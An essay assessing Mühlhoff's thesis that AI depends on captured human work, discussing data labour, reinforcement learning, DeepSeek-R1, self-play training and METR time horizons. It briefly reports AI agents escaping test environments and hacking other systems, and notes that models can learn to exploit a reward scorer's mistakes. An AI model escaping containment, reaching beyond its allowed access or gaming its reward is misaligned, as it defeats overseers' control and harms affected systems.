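Much writing on AI ethics asks how to make AI systems act in line with human values (the value alignment problem) or whether a machine could be a moral agent. Mühlhoff thinks that both questions start from genius AI and draw attention away from harms AI already causes. He denies that AI systems are conscious or capable of moral action, but he considers it useless to prove this to the public, because institutions will let machines judge if enough people believe that they can. He would rather ask who gains when that happens. In the manifesto, he argues that companies, rather than AI systems, need to be aligned, through regulation. He likewise calls for an ethics that goes beyond alignment debates and technical fixes in the short summary on his website, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025).

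But where a system's abilities came from doesn't determine what it can do with them. A chess player learns from teachers and books and still chooses her own moves. Similarly, a model that learned from the writing of millions of people can carry out a plan that none of them had in mind. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Keeping such agents within limits is now a practical problem, whether or not they are conscious or morally responsible.

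Mühlhoff's best reply again comes from Wiener. In the 1950s Wiener discussed the French philosopher Dominique Dubarle's idea of a *machine à gouverner*, a machine that would govern the whole planet. Wiener thought the danger was that a few people would use such machines to control everyone else, rather than that the machines would take control themselves. By the same reasoning, the companies are responsible for the break-ins because they built the agents and decided what the agents could reach. That is a good answer about who is to blame, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the next break-in. A law requiring companies to contain their agents will work only if engineers know how to do it, and finding out how is part of what alignment researchers do.

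Mühlhoff proposes a collective remedy because he thinks individuals can do very little. The applicant whom the software linked to drugs may never have told anyone anything about her health. The software learned from other people's data, so keeping her own data private wouldn't have protected her, and one user who quits makes no difference to the model. He therefore adopts the idea of collective responsibility from the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Hannah Arendt, which means working together to prevent future harm rather than dividing up the blame for the past. For now, users all do the same thing without doing it together, like people waiting for the same bus, an example Young took from Jean-Paul Sartre.

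Mühlhoff thinks people can want to change the apparatus even though it shapes what they want, because it shapes them only roughly and the differences between them make criticism and resistance possible. He wants people to act as citizens and press for strong regulation of the data industry, though he doesn't expect them to delete Google from their phones.

One of Mühlhoff's proposals is "predictive privacy", which would protect people against predictions of sensitive facts they have never disclosed. He argues that the EU's data protection law largely fails to address this danger because it covers personal data, while companies can often train predictive models on anonymous data.

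All this relies on democratic states to restrain the companies. Yet *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie* (Mühlhoff, 2026), a note on a Swiss television interview, lists the growing ties between technology companies and the state among the main dangers of AI, along with its use to sort people. The states that Mühlhoff counts on to regulate these companies may therefore also be their customers.

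## Does AI still depend on captured human work?

Mühlhoff's thesis contains four independent factual claims: that AI comes from human work, that it never stops needing more, that human data is scarcer than computing power, and that human ability limits what deep learning can achieve. In 2019 he had search engines and face recognition in mind. Language models, which write text and computer code and run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a harder test of these claims.

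### Does AI come from human work?

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of an existing text. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program raises the probability of the word the author wrote. Nobody has to label anything, because every text already contains the right answers. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but isn't yet very good at following instructions.

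Pretraining takes an enormous amount of writing. Mühlhoff reports in his book that OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT developed, on 500 billion words from books, forums, websites and online encyclopaedias. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

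For Mühlhoff, ChatGPT confirms what he had been saying about AI all along. The people who wrote its training text hadn't offered their work for that purpose, and OpenAI didn't ask them. But pretraining is an unusual case of capture, because developers copied text that already existed. Facebook had to design a tagging feature before it could collect names for faces, whereas nobody designed Wikipedia or a cookery forum to train language models. So Mühlhoff's second thesis, that developers turn machine-learning problems into interface-design problems, doesn't apply to the largest source of data for language models. Copying also captures much more than quick judgements, since a textbook can contain years of somebody's thinking.

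Mühlhoff mentions that OpenAI also paid Kenyan clickworkers, hired through a company called Sama, to annotate data for GPT-3. The journalist Billy Perrigo, who uncovered the contract, reported in *Time* in January 2023 that the workers took home less than $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI used their labels to build a filter that detects such text, not to train GPT-3 to produce language. It needed the filter because a model trained on text from the web also learns from this kind of material.

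The claim about origin is true, and it covers far more human work than Mühlhoff described in 2019.

### Does the need for people ever end?

Mühlhoff writes in the book that AI systems never finish training and never stop needing people. For chatbots, people's continuing contribution was at first mainly ratings. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model can score any number of answers that no person has read, so developers need far fewer human ratings than if people had to judge every answer.

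Chatbots trained like this became very good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to test whether it works. A financial analysis or an advertisement can't be tested this way, so AI companies now pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. A tax lawyer, for example, might specify that a good answer gives the correct deadline and mentions a particular exemption. A model can then grade thousands of answers against these criteria.

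This has become a large industry. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits professionals for AI developers and says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Its competitor Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises that its workers include Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists. Recruiters have also looked for chefs, police sergeants and experts in the humour of young teenagers.

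The advertised pay can be very good. Specialists can get $100 an hour or more, according to Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives a rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Average earnings look much lower. Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of large general-purpose models, as Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. With 30,000 people working each week, that makes

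$614 million × 0.65 / 26 weeks / 30,000 ≈ $510 a week each

or about five hours at $100. This is a rough estimate, because the number of workers is Mercor's own and may have changed during the year. Still, most contractors probably either work few hours or earn well below the advertised rates.

The work is also insecure. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of these workers for a feature in *The Verge*, and Longreads sums up the labour it describes as low-paying and precarious. One worker, called Katya in the Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the job. Mercor hired her to write questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria for a client whose name she never learned. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later said it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. In the United States,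 AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, lists unpaid training time and sudden loss of access to work among data workers' complaints. Workers have also sued Scale AI and Surge AI in California, claiming the companies wrongly treated them as contractors.

Mühlhoff's description of clickwork, in which companies turn people's weak economic position into computing power, fits Katya well but not a lawyer paid $400 an hour, who is expensive because few people can do her work.

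Ordinary users also contribute, without pay. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Someone who tells a chatbot that its code still crashes is then supplying verification data in Mühlhoff's sense. It is unclear how much this improves the models.

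Developers have found ways to rely on fewer people. They can use synthetic training data, which a model produces, and they can have a model do the rating. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI needed pairs of answers with the better one marked. It had its chatbot DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order because a judge may favour whichever comes first. It averaged the four verdicts and kept the pairs with a clear winner. This produced a final set of 66,000 pairs without a person having to choose between the answers. Some of the questions came from users who had agreed to share their data.

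Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards goes further. A program scores the model's answers, so the training needs neither human ratings nor a model that imitates them. The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from its base model without showing it any worked solutions. For each problem, the model produces 16 attempts. In mathematics, a simple rule compares the final answer with the known solution and gives 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. (The model also earns points for using the right format.) The training program then compares each attempt with the other 15 by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43:

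right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6

The program adjusts the model to make the four successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. It did this for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need more than forty years of full-time work.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its attempts also grew longer during training, and it increasingly went back over its own reasoning.

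People had still done a lot of the work beforehand. The mathematics set contained 26,000 exam and competition problems with known answers. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which enabled it to produce plausible attempts. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, they get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

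R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the public version, DeepSeek-R1, human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, a model produced more examples like theirs, and people checked the results. Together, the later training stages, which also used the AI-judged pairs, barely changed the score on the mathematics competition (79.8%). They raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers general requests, from 24.7% to 87.6%.

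*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the human-written problems as well, by having one model both set and solve problems. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For example, the model may have to work out what a program will print, and a computer then runs the program to check the answer. The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. A problem that it always or never solves earns nothing, and any other problem earns 1 minus the success rate. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, the problem earns 0.875, so the reward is highest for problems it can only just solve.

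Although the model practised only on code, its average score in mathematics rose by 10.9 points in one version and 15.2 in another. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since both versions started from pretrained models. The version that gained more started from a model specialised in code, and went from 3.6 points behind the other in mathematics to 0.7 ahead. So how much a model benefits from practising on its own seems to depend partly on what it has already learned from people.

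The claim that AI still needs human work is half right. AI companies still buy human judgement on a large scale, and DeepSeek-AI used human annotation for tasks such as writing, where no program can tell good answers from bad. It kept reinforcement learning on those tasks short, because a model trained for long against another model's scores learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. But a model can get much better at mathematics and code without anyone judging its answers. A trained model also keeps working without new human data. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and run it for years, though its information about current events will become increasingly out of date.

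### Is data the scarce resource?

Mühlhoff treats data as scarce and computing power as something anyone can rent, but current spending suggests otherwise. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. By comparison, Mercor's chief executive put its revenue at $2 billion a year, according to *Outlook Business*.

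The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's commitments run over several years and Mercor is only one supplier of data. But if Anthropic spread its commitments evenly over ten years, it would spend about $90 billion a year, or 45 times what all of Mercor's customers pay Mercor. Other data companies are too small to close that gap. Snorkel AI, for example, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

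Mühlhoff can fairly reply that developers took much of their text without paying for it and users provide their chats for free, so the bills understate how much AI companies owe to other people's work. This is a good argument about who deserves the money, but it doesn't show that data is scarce, because data can be plentiful even if it is essential and unpaid for.

It is more useful to ask what holds developers back. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that pays such prices is short of computers, and being able to rent them doesn't help much when other companies want to rent them too.

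Researchers worry about running out of human data. Zhao and colleagues developed their method partly because they doubt that people can keep producing enough good problems for models to learn from. The method uses computing power to produce the missing data, but it works only where a program can check the results. Elsewhere, expert judgement is still hard to replace, which is presumably why Mercor can charge for it.

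This claim is therefore false of AI in general. Good data is scarce in some fields, but computing power is also scarce, and companies spend far more on it than on data.

### Do human abilities set a limit?

Mühlhoff concluded in 2019 that the potential of deep learning is "inherently tied to the cognitive skills of human beings". He relied partly on Ng's one-second rule.

The research organisation METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

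AI hasn't improved 97,200-fold, even though twenty-seven hours is 97,200 times as long as Ng's one second. Ng was talking about a single judgement that almost anyone can make, while METR times whole projects by skilled people, including the typing and the waiting. METR's measure also requires only a 50% success rate, which would be useless for recognising faces. Ng also said that engineers could automate longer tasks by joining small pieces together, so perhaps the models just make many one-second judgements in a row.

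That is unlikely, because if a task consisted of 97,200 separate judgements and one mistake ruined it, a model that succeeded half the time could make only about one mistake in 140,000 judgements. No person is that reliable. Most likely, the models notice their mistakes and correct them, as people do on long projects. Ng's rule was reasonable in 2017 but no longer describes what AI can do.

Time horizons still don't settle whether human ability is a ceiling, because METR can only measure them on tasks that some person has finished. Mathematics offers a better test. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional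 case only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The models could not have been given this proof as a training example, because no one had found it before.

Mühlhoff could reply that people posed the problem and developed the mathematics around it. That is also true of human mathematicians' proofs, and nobody concludes that they can't go beyond their teachers. If "tied to" human skills only means that AI learned from people, then the claim that those skills set a ceiling on AI adds nothing to the claim about where its abilities came from.

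Mühlhoff's inference was better suited to supervised learning, where people supply the right answers and the model learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek-AI makes much the same point about models that learn by imitating human reasoning. With a checkable reward, people only need a way to recognise a right answer, which is often much easier than finding one. In 2017, before Mühlhoff wrote, DeepMind's AlphaZero had already learned chess and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and become stronger than any human player.

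Human judgement keeps a special role where it defines success. For example, a joke for thirteen-year-olds is funny only if thirteen-year-olds laugh, so a developer has to find out what they think. Even then, the claim that human skills set a ceiling for deep learning is false, because a model could learn to write funnier jokes than any person can.
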